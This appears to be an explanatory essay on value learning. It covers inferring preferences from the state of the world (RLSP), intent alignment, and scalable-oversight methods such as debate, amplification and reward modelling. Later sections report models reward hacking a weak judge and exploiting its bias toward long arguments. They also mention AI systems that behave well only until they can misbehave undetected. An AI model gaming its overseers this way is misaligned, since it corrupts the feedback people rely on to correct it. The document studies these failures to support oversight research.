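After ten crossings, the vase would be about 2,800 times as likely to be intact if she wants it intact as if she doesn't care. The room is much weaker evidence of whether she likes the carpet, because it looks the same whichever way she went around. If she wants the vase intact and also likes the carpet by one unit, the vase's chance of surviving two crossings rises from 88% to 93%, because the detour is more pleasant.

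Instead of comparing a short list of attitudes, RLSP starts with some weights and repeatedly adjusts them in the direction that makes s₀ more probable. Where actions have certain outcomes, that direction is

average over the pasts that fit of (features in that past − features expected if the current weights were right)

Each past counts in proportion to its probability under the current weights. If v starts at 0, Alice has a 58% chance of walking over the vase on each crossing under the model, but she never does so in any past that fits the observed state. The slope is 2 × 0.576, or about 1.15, so the algorithm raises v. At v = 3 the slope is only 0.13, but it never reaches zero, so v would keep rising if the algorithm used the likelihood alone. Shah and colleagues prevented this with a prior that favours small weights. With a bell-shaped prior centred on zero and a standard deviation of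 1, v would settle at about 0.8 after two crossings and 1.8 after ten.

Even ten crossings allow 59,049 possible pasts, of which 1,024 fit the observed state. RLSP avoids listing them by keeping running totals for each state and updating them one step at a time. This works only in worlds small enough for a computer to list every state.

The calculation also relies on a model of how Alice plans. If she wanted the vase broken but always chose the worst actions for achieving her goals, she would leave the room in the same state. RLSP rules out this possibility by assuming that Alice is Boltzmann-rational. The no-free-lunch theorem implies that some assumption about her planning is necessary.

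### Five small worlds

Shah and colleagues tested RLSP in five simulated grids. In most of them they gave the robot a specified reward that left out something Alice cared about. The robot then maximised

inferred reward + λ × specified reward

where λ sets how much the instruction counts. The researchers tuned this trade-off for every method they compared. They included a specified reward because the inferred one usually rates s₀ as the best possible state, so a robot following it alone might just stand still.

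They compared RLSP with three simpler robots. One followed only the specified reward. Another was penalized for any difference between the current features and those of s₀. The third used relative reachability, a penalty Victoria Krakovna and colleagues designed for actions that make other states harder to reach than they would be if the robot did nothing.

| Environment | Specified reward only | Penalty for any difference | Relative reachability | RLSP |
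|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase on the way to the door | fails | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds |
| Moving toy train | fails | fails | succeeds | succeeds |
| Apples in a basket | fails | fails | fails | succeeds |
| Batteries, when the instruction mentions the train | succeeds | partly succeeds | partly succeeds | succeeds |
| Batteries, when it doesn't | fails | fails | fails | succeeds |
| Vase far from Alice's route | fails | succeeds | succeeds | fails |

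The toy train runs around a track and breaks if the robot steps on it. The robot penalized for any difference from s₀ broke the train immediately, because a broken train stays where it is. RLSP put no weight on the train's location, since Alice's preferences about it would not help explain s₀.

In the apple environment, the specified reward was zero everywhere. The robot found two apples in a basket that had been empty when Alice started, inferred that she wanted apples there, and went on picking them. The two penalties could not have produced this behaviour because they only discourage change. The comparison shows that RLSP can do something the penalties can't, but not that it is better at what they were designed to do.

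The battery example tests whether a robot can recognise when people want a change that looks harmful. The train stops after ten steps without a new battery, and Alice has used one of her two batteries to keep it running. RLSP used the other for the same purpose. It could not determine whether Alice wanted the train to run or wanted to get rid of batteries, so it gave some weight to both. This did no harm here, but a robot with many batteries might have started throwing them away.

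RLSP failed when the vase stood far from any route that Alice would take but on the robot's route to the door. In the worked example, suppose that walking over the vase takes Alice six extra units of effort instead of saving her one. The vase then survives two crossings with a probability of at least 95%, whichever of the three attitudes she has, so its survival is very weak evidence of her attitude. RLSP correctly inferred almost nothing about the vase, and the robot walked over it. Both penalties would have saved the vase, whereas inferred preferences protect only what people had a real opportunity to damage.

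Oddly, the failure disappeared when the robot was not told where Alice had started. Its inference then included pasts in which she began at the purple door, from which the shortest path to her own goal went over the vase. In the other environments, assuming that she could have started anywhere made some of the inferred weights smaller, but the robot still behaved well in all of them.

The robot must also assume how long Alice has been acting. If it guesses too short a time, it learns little, because one or two actions could have served many goals. If it guesses too long a time, it still learns what to avoid but gets worse at learning what to do. For example, if it assumes Alice picked only two apples in 100 steps, it will conclude that she didn't want apples very much.

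### What the robot has to know already

Shah explained in a companion post on the Alignment Forum that a single state can reveal so much only because the method assumes the robot already knows how its world works and which features matter. CHAI's *Rohin Shah Publishes Blog Posts on Learning Preferences* (2019) announced this post on 14 February, together with the more popular blog post.

The robot has to know, for example, that broken vases don't mend themselves and that the toy train moves without Alice's help. Without this knowledge, it could only look for patterns and preserve them. For example, most cliffs have no warning signs near them, so it might stop people from putting any up. Wrong knowledge is also dangerous, since a robot that doesn't know dust settles by itself would conclude that Alice wants her vase dusty. Shah was not very worried about this requirement, because how the world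 works is a matter of fact, and he expected powerful AI systems to learn it anyway.

Shah was less sure about features. If the reward could be any function of the state, the robot could explain the room perfectly with a reward of 1 for this state and 0 for every other. This is much like the greedy explanation in Armstrong and Mindermann's proof. A short list of sensible features excludes that reward, but somebody has to choose the list. Shah wondered whether there are natural ways to divide up the world that any capable system would find, or whether they only seem natural because people use them. If people's features reflect their values, a designer who writes them down has already supplied part of what the robot was meant to learn.

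Some preferences leave no trace that RLSP could use. People want oxygen in the atmosphere, but they did not put it there. The robot might even infer from what people have done to the air that they want more carbon dioxide. RLSP also assumes that one person shaped the room and that this person's plans ended on the day the robot arrived. If Alice is moving house tomorrow, it would infer that she likes living among cardboard boxes. Shah admitted that he and his colleagues noticed this error only when they had nearly finished, and that they left it in because the method worked well enough.

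### Running the past backwards

*Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) extended the idea to simulated bodies that move continuously, where no computer could list all the states. Its algorithm, Deep RLSP, samples likely pasts instead of summing over every possible one.

One neural network guesses the action that led to the observed state, and another guesses the state in which that action was taken. Repeating these two guesses takes the simulation up to ten steps into the past. From there the algorithm runs forwards again, using behaviour trained to maximise the current estimate of the reward. It then updates the weights:

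change in θ ∝ average features going backwards − average features going forwards

Suppose the current estimate is that Alice wants the vase broken. The backward simulation starts from an intact vase, so it includes an intact vase, but the forward simulation breaks it. The update therefore raises the reward for intact vases, and the process stops when the two simulations agree.

Deep RLSP also learns its own features, using a network trained to convert each state into 30 numbers and reconstruct the state from them. It learns these features from separate data, usually random movements, because one observed state contains too little information to determine them. It still needs a model of how the environment works, though. Lindner and colleagues learned the backward model but took the forward one from the simulator. When they tried to learn the forward model as well, the resulting behaviour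 did not transfer to the actual environment.

They tested the method on a pendulum, a two-legged runner called the Cheetah and a one-legged Hopper. For each task, they trained an expert on the true reward and gave Deep RLSP a few snapshots of the expert in action. A snapshot included the speed of each joint, which made the task easier than working from a photograph. One rival method, AverageFeatures, ignored the past and simply rewarded states that resembled the snapshots. Another, GAIL, imitates an expert's behaviour, and it also received the action and the next state for each snapshot. With ten snapshots, the average scores were:

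| Task | Expert | Deep RLSP | AverageFeatures | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance a pendulum | 1,000 | 335 | 3 | 1,000 |
| Cheetah running forwards | 13,236 | 6,917 | 6,245 | −296 |
| Cheetah running backwards | 13,361 | 7,917 | 12,829 | −283 |
| Hopper, with a penalty for falling | 3,363 | 2,998 | 3,103 | 784 |
| Hopper, when a fall ends the attempt | 3,274 | 47 | 159 | 813 |

Deep RLSP learned to run and hop without receiving a reward, which is impressive given so little information. Lindner and Shah note that training the Cheetah to run forwards from human judgements instead takes 750 comparisons between video clips. But the scores are little evidence that simulating the past helped. AverageFeatures did about as well as Deep RLSP or better on the Cheetah and the Hopper, and with a single snapshot it scored higher on everything except the pendulum. The pendulum result is shaky, since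 each score is an average of three runs, and the spread is what one success and two failures would produce. For that task, the researchers also had to add examples of expert balancing to the data from which Deep RLSP learned its features.

The gridworlds from the 2019 paper provide better evidence. With the original hand-made features, Deep RLSP behaved as RLSP had in all of them, while AverageFeatures failed in several. AverageFeatures rewards resemblance to the observed state, which is a poor goal when keeping things as they are requires using something up. In the battery environment, for example, it inferred that the robot should leave the last battery alone because the observed state still contained it.

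Lindner and colleagues also tried skills for which nobody had written a reward function. From a single snapshot, Deep RLSP learned to balance the Cheetah on its front leg and hop slowly forwards, although the Cheetah sometimes fell on its back. A snapshot of a jump was less informative, and Deep RLSP needed 50 snapshots to match the original jump fairly closely. AverageFeatures produced nothing similar to either skill. The researchers judged similarity by watching videos, because their attempt to measure it was inconclusive.

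When the researchers used the learned rewards to train new behaviour for much longer, the results got worse. The simulated Cheetah jumped erratically, or fell over and did forward flips instead of balancing. The rewards were good enough to optimise weakly but not strongly. Shah was reluctant to let a powerful system maximise an inferred utility function for the same reason. The researchers saw signs that a more compute-intensive version of the training would reduce the problem.

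In their experiments, the expert and the learner also had the same body, so the learner could copy the inferred behaviour directly. A household robot that finds a basket of apples would instead have to work out what Alice wants and then decide how to help. The state of a room also cannot reveal what its owner has wanted but failed to achieve. If Bob's room is messy because he is too busy to clean it, the mess is little evidence of how clean he would like it to be.

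### Household robots and their owners' habits

Later research on household robots also infers preferences from where people put things, but with more data and without reconstructing the past. *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context* (2025) introduces PARSEC, a benchmark with 432 arrangements of household objects by 72 people, each of whom arranged the same space six times. A model receives five of a person's arrangements and part of the sixth, and has to place the remaining objects as that person would. It is easier to distinguish a habit from an accident with several arrangements by one person than with a single state.

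*Household navigation and manipulation for everyday object rearrangement tasks* (2023) relies on people's ratings of where objects belong. Since nobody has rated every object, the system fills in the gaps from the ratings of people with similar tastes. It treats an object as misplaced if its location is not among the ten most likely. If Alice's keys are in the fruit bowl, this system would probably move them, while RLSP would tend to infer that she wanted them there. Either could be right, because some people keep their keys in the fruit bowl and others drop them there by mistake.

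*Explaining Why Things Go Where They Go* (Meng and Carreno-Medrano, 2025) addresses a problem close to that of choosing features. It proposes four reasons for putting an object somewhere: it fits the space, it is within easy reach, it belongs with related objects, or people would expect to find it there. A planner using preferences taken from participants produced arrangements close to the participants' own. Four readable features are easier to check than 30 numbers from a neural network, but people again had to supply them.

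These projects have aims similar to RLSP's, which is weak evidence that they descend from it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) and *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) both cite the 2019 paper, so people who study reward learning still knew of it.

### How the project relates to the series

Neither RLSP paper cites the value learning series. As with Shah's experiments on learning biases, the series cannot have prompted the research, which began before the essays appeared. *The Implicit Preference Information in an Initial State*, an early version with the same algorithm and the same kind of tests, was part of a 2018 workshop at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The 2019 paper also cites a forum post with an access date of 26 September 2018, more than a month before Shah's newsletter introduced the first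 essays.

The value learning series' arguments do appear in the companion post, which Shah wrote shortly after finishing the series. He warned against using the inferred preferences as a utility function, arguing in part that an AI system without a good model of human mistakes cannot exceed human performance. A room reflects Alice's failures as well as her aims, and a robot that can't distinguish them will mostly leave the room as she left it. He described the method as a way to prevent some bad outcomes and learn what people don't want, without asking them for more feedback.

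In the post, Shah also linked the method to his essay on following human norms. In his most concrete picture of a good future, AI systems understand how to behave normally in human society and help people make progress and better decisions. AI systems could learn some of this common sense from the state of the world. He contrasted this approach with impact penalties, which he feared would be either too weak to prevent catastrophe or so strong that the robot could do nothing useful. Learning people's preferences means giving up on a penalty that works regardless of what people value, but it lets the robot make changes they want.

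In the comments, a reader asked what would prevent catastrophe in an AI system that used RLSP. Shah replied that, if he had to answer, RLSP would be part of a system that followed norms and so did nothing too crazy. But he said that RLSP solved none of the theoretical problems with such systems, and that he had no account of how the observation would lead to solving AI safety. The reader also asked how RLSP compared with recording many people for months and applying IRL. Shah guessed that the recordings would work much better, because they contain more data and RLSP is more sensitive to errors in its assumptions. He thought the reward from RLSP might be safer to maximise, since it favours leaving things alone, but he expected both approaches to be bad.

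### Was the vase ever the problem?

In 2023 Matthew Barnett, who had taken part in alignment discussions on LessWrong since 2019, used Shah and Krasheninnikov's blog post as evidence that alignment researchers had revised their account of the field's history. He asked readers to imagine that, between 2024 and 2029, someone builds a robot that cleans a room well without breaking vases, respects basic moral norms and lets its owner shut it down. Barnett argued that, according to the blog post, building this robot would solve a substantial part of the problem. He expected many people on LessWrong to reply that this had never been the hard part.

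Barnett pointed out that the blog post presents the careless robot as a problem and spends the rest of the post on a solution. The post also explicitly sets aside whether systems behave well in unfamiliar conditions, so he thought nobody could claim it was really about that question. He believed that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading language model, already acted on what people meant most of the time. He concluded that researchers should have become noticeably more optimistic, though not that alignment was solved.

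Barnett's robot does not exist yet. In October 2026 the robotics news site Robohub reported that no robot could reliably do laundry from start to finish. But he was concerned with whether machines follow people's intentions, and language models are better evidence about that than a robot's skill at folding shirts.

Several people replied that they had never considered the vase example central. Christiano said he had long expected AI systems to predict what people would approve of well before they became catastrophically dangerous. He had worried more about systems whose proposals people could not understand, and about systems that behave well only until they can get away with misbehaving. Barnett agreed that Christiano's past views had held up better than most. Another commenter recalled a discussion in which Demski warned that methods for stopping present systems from breaking vases might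 fail badly for very intelligent ones. Barnett thought this was weaker evidence, because wanting a solution that scales is different from predicting that the problem will be easy at human level.

A reply on MIRI's behalf cited *The Value Learning Problem*, one of the institute's early core papers, which warned that a machine could understand its designers' intentions without acting on them. Barnett answered that he was talking about action too. He read the paper as saying that machines would easily come to understand intentions, but not that machines as capable as people would readily do what their users meant.

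Shah advised against drawing strong conclusions from blog posts written for machine learning researchers, and especially from conference papers. Authors often couldn't give their real reasons for the work because reviewers would object. He had heard second-hand of a reviewer who found a paper technically solid but wanted to reject it because it was motivated by the safety of artificial general intelligence, which the reviewer did not believe in. Shah also said he had never largely agreed with LessWrong, and gave the series as an example.

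The companion post supports Shah. He wrote it for alignment researchers at the time, not in response to Barnett, and in it he denied that RLSP would prevent catastrophe. He therefore did not regard the vase-breaking robot as the whole alignment problem. But Shah also recalled that until about mid-2019 he probably still saw a significant problem in the possibility that small errors in a machine's values could ruin the outcome. This partly supports Barnett's reading of the blog post, since Shah considered the vase a real part of the problem, and language models have since made that part look easier than he thought at the time.

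Alex Turner, who had developed his own impact penalty, objected to a different sentence in the blog post, which says that systems trained with reinforcement learning optimise only what their reward function specifies. Turner argued that this is false and likely to mislead readers, because a system shaped by rewards during training need not pursue reward afterwards. For example, a robot rewarded for reaching a purple door might learn to approach anything purple. Shah agreed that the sentence was not literally true but defended it as reasonable shorthand for its intended audience.

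Barnett continued the argument in a separate discussion, where his opponent held that good behaviour from weak systems was unsurprising because Bostrom had predicted that AI would seem safer as it improved, until it became capable enough to turn on people. Barnett replied that this would be a good answer if language models were only pretending to cooperate, which he did not believe. His opponent pointed out that Bostrom's warning also covers a system that sincerely tries to please its users until it finds a better way to achieve a slightly wrong goal. Barnett accepted that alignment might still become very difficult above some level of intelligence, and his opponent said that language models had made him somewhat more hopeful. They still disagreed about whether the good behaviour would last once AI systems could pursue long-term goals, which the models of 2023 did badly.

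## Did the series cause the turn to intent alignment and scalable oversight?

The series explained the turn to intent alignment and scalable oversight more than it caused it. Shah wanted researchers to stop looking for a utility function that a powerful AI system could safely maximise. Much of the field did move from that search towards building systems that try to help, and towards ways for people to supervise work they could not judge unaided. But other people made the main proposals of this kind, and most were public before Shah's first essay. Both the series and the change owe a great deal to Christiano.

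### A system that is trying to help

*Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (Christiano, 2018) calls an AI system aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. Christiano later called this property intent alignment, for instance in a 2021 interview with Filan on AXRP, a podcast about AI risk.

Christiano's definition of alignment covers a system's motives, but not its knowledge or skill. An assistant that buys Alice apples because it believes she likes them, when she prefers oranges, has made a mistake but is still aligned. An aligned assistant would also try to follow her preferences about how it finds out what she wants. Suppose getting the wrong fruit is ten times as bad for her as being asked a question. The assistant should then ask if it has more than a 10% chance of being wrong. If it is 80% sure she wants apples, it should ask, and if it is 95% sure, it should just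 buy them.

Soon after the Alignment Forum reposted Christiano's essay in November 2018, Shah left a comment contrasting two ways to divide up the alignment problem. Researchers had usually tried to define the right behaviour first and then work out how to get it, which he called the definition-optimization decomposition. Ambitious value learning attempts the first step, the definition. Christiano's essay suggested a motivation-competence decomposition instead, in which designers first build a system that is trying to do what people want and then make it competent enough to succeed.

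Shah preferred to start with motivation, mainly because a well-meaning system that lacks competence will probably cause small problems, while a slightly wrong definition can lead to disaster once a powerful system optimises it, by Goodhart's law. He also pointed out that people manage to have good motives. He could easily imagine someone sincerely trying to help him, but not someone who knew the optimal behaviour for his goals. Finally, the field had been modelling AI systems as utility maximisers for some time, with many negative results and few positive ones.

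This approach doesn't need a complete utility function, because it treats knowing what people want as part of the assistant's competence, which can be partial. The assistant needs a rough idea of how much Alice cares about fruit, but it doesn't need to rank every possible future, including those nobody has worked out preferences about yet. It can ask when it is unsure and correct its behavior as it learns more.

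Corrigibility is both a consequence of intent alignment and a safeguard. An assistant that is trying to help Alice, and knows it may be wrong about her, has a reason to keep her informed and let her stop it. Shah hoped this would also make small errors in motivation less dangerous. A system with slightly wrong motives might still want its operators to correct it, and so end up closer to what they intended. He admitted this depended a lot on what "slightly" meant.

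One reader agreed with most of Shah's comment but objected that the new division moved urgent problems out of "alignment" and into "competence". An AI system that sincerely wants to help could still give people power faster than their moral judgement can adapt, or produce philosophical arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive. Shah thought a well-motivated system would easily see that it should help people understand their values and avoid irreversible, high-impact actions in the meantime. The reader asked how the system could tell which actions are high-impact without a utility function, since almost any action might destroy something important if the system is very unsure what people value. Shah's argument works best where people already roughly agree on what would be a disaster. Christiano conceded that he should not have used a definition to suggest which problems were less urgent.

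A later reviewer on the forum raised a difficulty closer to the series. A system that uses IRL with a bad model of human behaviour could infer an entirely wrong reward function and arguably still be trying to do what its user wants. The reviewer asked how to distinguish such a mistake from the pursuit of an unrelated goal. Shah agreed that a well-meaning system could in theory make a catastrophic mistake, but he would find it surprising, especially if its designers had aimed for corrigibility. His answer addressed how likely such mistakes are, but did not clarify the distinction. Christiano had called his own definition "extremely imprecise".

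### Three ways to supervise work that people cannot judge

To train a system to be helpful, people have to distinguish helpful behaviour from behaviour that only looks helpful, which is hard when the system knows more than they do. Three proposals from 2018 address this by using AI systems to help people judge AI behaviour.

#### Iterated amplification

On the Future of Life Institute's podcast in April 2019, Shah described iterated amplification as a cycle that starts with a person whom the designers already trust:

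1. Train a fast AI system to answer questions roughly as the person would.
2. Give the person a harder question. She splits it into smaller questions, sends them to copies of the fast system and combines the answers.
3. Train a new fast system to answer as this slow team does.
4. Repeat with the new system.

Training loses some ability, but teamwork adds more than was lost. In Shah's illustration, a fast system trained from a person at level 5 reaches level 4, a team of its copies reaches level 8, and the next fast system, trained from the team, reaches level 7.

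Each round lets the system imitate a deeper tree of reasoning. If every question splits into three smaller ones and the tree goes ten levels down, it contains 88,573 questions. One person spending ten minutes on each would need more than seven working years to answer them all. The trained system would approximate the result without anyone doing all that work.

This scheme does not require inferring a hidden goal from behaviour, so it does not need a theory of human failings such as procrastination. It assumes that people reason well and with good intentions for short stretches, and that hard problems can be divided into parts that fit into such stretches. Ought, a research organisation, was testing the second assumption, known as the factored cognition hypothesis. A difficult case would be a team solving the last problem in a differential geometry textbook when no member knows the subject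 and each has only ten minutes. Good motives must also survive every round of training, which Shah called an open problem. The hope is that the slow team is cleverer than the system it is training, and so can set rewards that the system cannot game.

#### Debate

Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in May 2018. Two equally capable AI systems give different answers to a question and take turns arguing, and a person decides which gave more information that was true and useful. The winner receives a training reward of +1 and the loser −1.

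Let q be the probability that the judge sides with an honest debater against a dishonest one. Then

average reward for honesty = q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1

Debaters do better by being honest if q is above one half and by lying if it is below. The judge doesn't need to know the answer beforehand, since each debater has a reason to expose the other's errors. But lies must be easier to expose than to defend, and the judge has to recognise an error once a debater points it out. Even if q is above one half on average, it may be below one half on subjects where judges share a prejudice, and training will then reward whatever flatters that prejudice.

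#### Recursive reward modelling

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) starts with ordinary reward modeling, in which people judge an AI system's behaviour, a reward model learns to predict their judgements, and the system trains to earn a high reward from that model. The paper proposes repeating this on harder tasks, with the system from each round helping people evaluate the next system.

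"Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling" gives the example of a system that writes fantasy novels. Reading each draft would take people too long, so they first train AI assistants to summarise the plot, check the grammar and describe how the characters develop. Each of these tasks is easier than writing a novel. With the assistants' help, people can judge the novels and train the system that writes them.

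Leike and colleagues state two assumptions. AI systems can learn people's intentions accurately enough, and for many tasks it is easier to judge a result than to produce it. The second is familiar from mathematics, where checking a solution is often much easier than finding one. They compare one round of assistance with a statement of the form

there is an x such that, for every y, φ(x, y) holds

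One system proposes a piece of work, such as a novel, and another looks for a flaw that would make it fail, such as a plot hole. The user only has to check that flaw.

Leike and colleagues admit two weaknesses. If the assistants neglect some aspect of the novel, the system writing it may do anything with that aspect. Errors may also grow from one round to the next. If each round's evaluations were 95% reliable and every error carried over, reliability would fall to about 60% after ten rounds. They hope to make the process self-correcting, for instance by training systems to look for earlier mistakes.

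#### What these methods assume about people

Shah proposed in the series that researchers ask what any alignment scheme assumes about human feedback. All three of these methods assume that people judge correctly when a question is small enough, or when someone has shown them the relevant flaw. That is also a mistake model, but a much less demanding one than IRL needs, because IRL has to explain everything a person does, including Alice's nine days of delay. With these methods, the designers choose which judgements to ask for and can arrange good conditions for making them. Leike and colleagues similarly note that asking for coffee every morning at eight is easier than demonstrating the wish by making it oneself for several days.

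### What came first

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2016 | Amodei, Steinhardt, Christiano and others describe the problem of scalable oversight |
| 2017 | Christiano, Leike and others train AI systems from people's comparisons of their behaviour |
| 7 April 2018 | Christiano publishes his definition of alignment |
| May 2018 | Irving, Christiano and Amodei propose debate |
| October 2018 | Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei publish a paper on iterated amplification |
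| By 5 November 2018 | Shah has published the preface and first three essays of the series |
| 11 November 2018 | The first part of the series ends |
| 19 November 2018 | Leike and colleagues publish recursive reward modelling |
| 10 January 2019 | The part on narrow value learning begins |
| 3 February 2019 | Shah's conclusion lists corrigibility among the alternatives, with a link to Christiano's essay |
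| 28 January 2020 | Shah's review of the field recommends intent alignment as the aim |

#### Did the series cause the turn?

The dates nearly rule out the series as a cause of the proposals themselves. Debate was proposed months before the series began. The amplification paper appeared at about the time the series began, so the work behind it must have been done earlier. The recursive reward modelling paper came out eight days after the first part of the series ended, too little time to conceive and write a long paper.

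The contents of the reward modelling paper are further evidence for this. Leike and colleagues thank Christiano and several dozen other people, but not Shah. They cite Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem as a reason to doubt IRL, but they do not cite the series. Yet they reach much the same practical conclusion as the series. They want the user to communicate her intentions "for the task at hand" instead of having the agent learn everything she values. This is close to what Shah meant by narrow value learning.

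Leike and colleagues used the same mathematical device as Shah but drew a more optimistic conclusion. Shah had fitted a utility function to a twitching robot to show how little such functions rule out. Leike and colleagues described a reward function that gives reward only when a system's history is in the set of acceptable histories. They used it to show that a correct reward function exists, so looking for one is not hopeless in principle. They acknowledged that learning it in practice was a separate problem.

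The series could still have persuaded people who took up oversight research later. The best evidence would be testimony from those people. The closest thing is the LessWrong moderator's comment that the series had changed their thinking, which does not show that it changed what anyone worked on.

#### Did it explain a turn already under way?

In his comment on Christiano's essay, Shah said he expected many researchers to reply that any sufficiently intelligent system will behave like a utility maximiser, so nobody can avoid defining its goal. He said he hoped to write about why he disagreed, and later added a link to the second part of the series. At least some of the series therefore defended Christiano's approach against its most obvious objection.

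Readers found the explanation useful. One called Shah's comment the best concise argument they had read for building something that doesn't look like a utility maximiser. Another nominated Christiano's essay for LessWrong's review of the best posts of 2018, mainly because of the comment. Both praised a comment that condenses the series' argument, so their praise is only indirect evidence about the series itself. A third nominator credited the essay with clarifying what they saw as the core problem, which shows that Christiano could persuade people without Shah's help.

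#### Did both come from Christiano?

The series largely caused the turn to intent alignment and scalable oversight. Christiano helped write the 2016 paper on scalable oversight, the 2017 paper on learning from comparisons, and the papers on debate and amplification. Steinhardt, who like Christiano contributed to two of the essays that Shah reposted, also co-wrote the 2016 paper. The sceptical and constructive sides of the argument thus came from an overlapping group of people who had worked on both for years.

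The turn had sources besides Christiano. Shah's discouraging experiments with human biases had already made him doubt IRL, and his colleagues at CHAI had developed assistance games, in which a robot learns a person's reward function while helping her. Shah later described intent alignment as a generalisation of these games. A system that is trying to help will gather information about what people want, and designers might get this behaviour without assuming that each person has a fixed reward function and already knows it.

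The second and third explanations are compatible and together fit the evidence well. Christiano and his collaborators developed most of the new programme, while Shah made the case against the old one and showed readers how the two were connected. The papers on debate, amplification and reward modelling would almost certainly exist without the series, but fewer forum readers might have understood why anyone wanted an alternative to finding the right utility function.

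### From the series to Google DeepMind

The series' most direct link to current research is Shah, who now heads artificial general intelligence (AGI) safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. In a podcast interview on 4 December 2025, he told Robert Wiblin that catastrophic misalignment was plausible but unlikely. He thought it was harder to get safety work implemented inside a company with competing priorities than to decide which work to do.

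In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) set out the company's plan for preventing severe harm. They distinguish misalignment, in which an AI system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend, from mistakes, in which it causes harm without realising. This closely resembles the division between motivation and competence. Like Shah in 2018, they consider failures of competence less dangerous, and they leave mistakes out of the plan because ordinary testing and safety engineering should make severe harm from them very unlikely. The match is inexact because they use "knowingly" broadly enough to cover a system whose training has convinced it that some harmful action is good.

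Their first line of defence is to train a system to pursue the intended goals, using what they call amplified oversight. They want a person's feedback to be as good as it would be if she understood all the system's reasons for an answer and had unlimited time to reflect on it. Their main example is debate. Suppose an AI system writes a contract several thousand pages long. Expert lawyers would need a very long time to check it, but a second system could point to a flaw in a few lines, and a person could quickly decide whether the flaw is real.

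Shah and colleagues also suggest training systems to tell users what they are doing, to check before important irreversible actions, and to pause after unexpectedly negative feedback. These are corrigible habits, and none requires a theory of what people ultimately value. A second line of defence, in case the training has failed, is to limit the AI system's access and monitor it constantly, as a company would with an employee it does not trust.

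Much of this agrees with the series, but Shah and colleagues justify it differently. They think powerful systems may arrive by 2030, so they want methods that developers can quickly add to existing training. They also see no fundamental obstacle to AI systems surpassing people, so human supervisors will need help from AI. Someone who had never heard of coherence theorems or Armstrong's planners could reach the same plan from those two premises. DeepMind also had its own history with the subject, since Tom Everitt and Shane Legg helped write both the 2018 paper on reward modelling and the 2025 plan.

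The plan retains some traces of Shah's earlier writing, such as listing a 2020 survey by Shah among previous reviews of the field. This is evidently the *AI Alignment 2018-19 Review*, which had restated the series' argument. The plan's vocabulary, however, comes from elsewhere. Shah and his co-authors write of modelling people's "deviations", where he would once have written "mistake model", and the plan uses "mistakes" to mean errors made by AI systems.

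### Do supervisors' errors bring the problem back?

Shah and colleagues mention those deviations to answer an objection. Amplified oversight breaks a question that is too hard to judge into ones people can supposedly answer, but people may be systematically biased even about fairly simple questions. If so, the system will learn to satisfy the bias, and somebody will still need a model of human error. They reply that researchers could model the deviations and correct for them if this proves to be a problem in practice. That would bring back the method whose difficulties the series described, but only for simple judgements and as a last resort.

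Experiments in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) suggest that the problem does arise in practice. The Google DeepMind study, whose last author is Shah, trained a language model to solve competition-style mathematics problems. A weaker model, which never learned from its errors, judged whether the answers were right. In the debate version, the stronger model also trained as a critic, arguing against its own solutions. The judge voted eight times on each solution. If six votes favoured the solution, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

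Without a critic, the model soon learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. Its rewards went up while its accuracy went down, a pattern known as reward hacking. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without debate and 77.3% for a model trained on the true answers. Debate therefore closed

(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 45%

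of the gap. The difference in peak accuracy is small. It matters more that accuracy with debate stayed near its peak, because designers without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

Debate worked only after the researchers had dealt with one of the judge's biases. In early runs, the judge favoured long arguments, so the critic learned to write longer ones and soon won on almost every problem. Limiting critiques to 150 words fixed this, though it sometimes kept the critic from explaining its point properly. Kenton and colleagues think that debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge unless designers restrict them. Their word limit is a small mistake model, a hand-built correction for a systematic error, like the ones the series had imagined engineers building for human biases. They could recognise the error because mathematics problems have known answers, whereas on a question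 of values, a judge who prefers long arguments may appear to have been persuaded.

Debate can also fail when the judge accepts a critic's claims without checking them. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that, in experiments on code and logic problems, critics helped only when they were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked their claims. In two pairings of models, debate made no difference, and the judges checked far less once a critic had spoken. A single critique gave most of the benefit, and further rounds of rebuttal added nothing measurable. Kenton and colleagues found that an extra round helped when they made their judge even weaker, but they were training the debaters, and a model in training has time to find the judge's weaknesses.

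All these judges were AI systems. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested people in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, using ten unfamiliar scientific and technological subjects. They arranged the groups so that about half of the judges began with a mistaken general belief, such as that supersonic airliners had never existed. Each judge chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. In the comparison condition, consultancy, a single AI system argued for one of the statements and answered the judge's questions. The five experiments with people produced 507 judgements.

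| Judges and method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, debate, then a question on a related point | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| People, debate, weighted vote of several judges | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| People, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |

Debate moved people towards the truth despite their prior beliefs, which is the most encouraging result here for human oversight. But people who had read a debate were still only slightly more accurate than the 50% expected from guessing. With q at 0.576, an honest debater would earn an average reward of only 0.15. The improvement on related points was too small to distinguish from chance in this experiment. The debaters also did not train against these judges, so the study doesn't measure how well people would resist a system that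 had learned to exploit their weaknesses.

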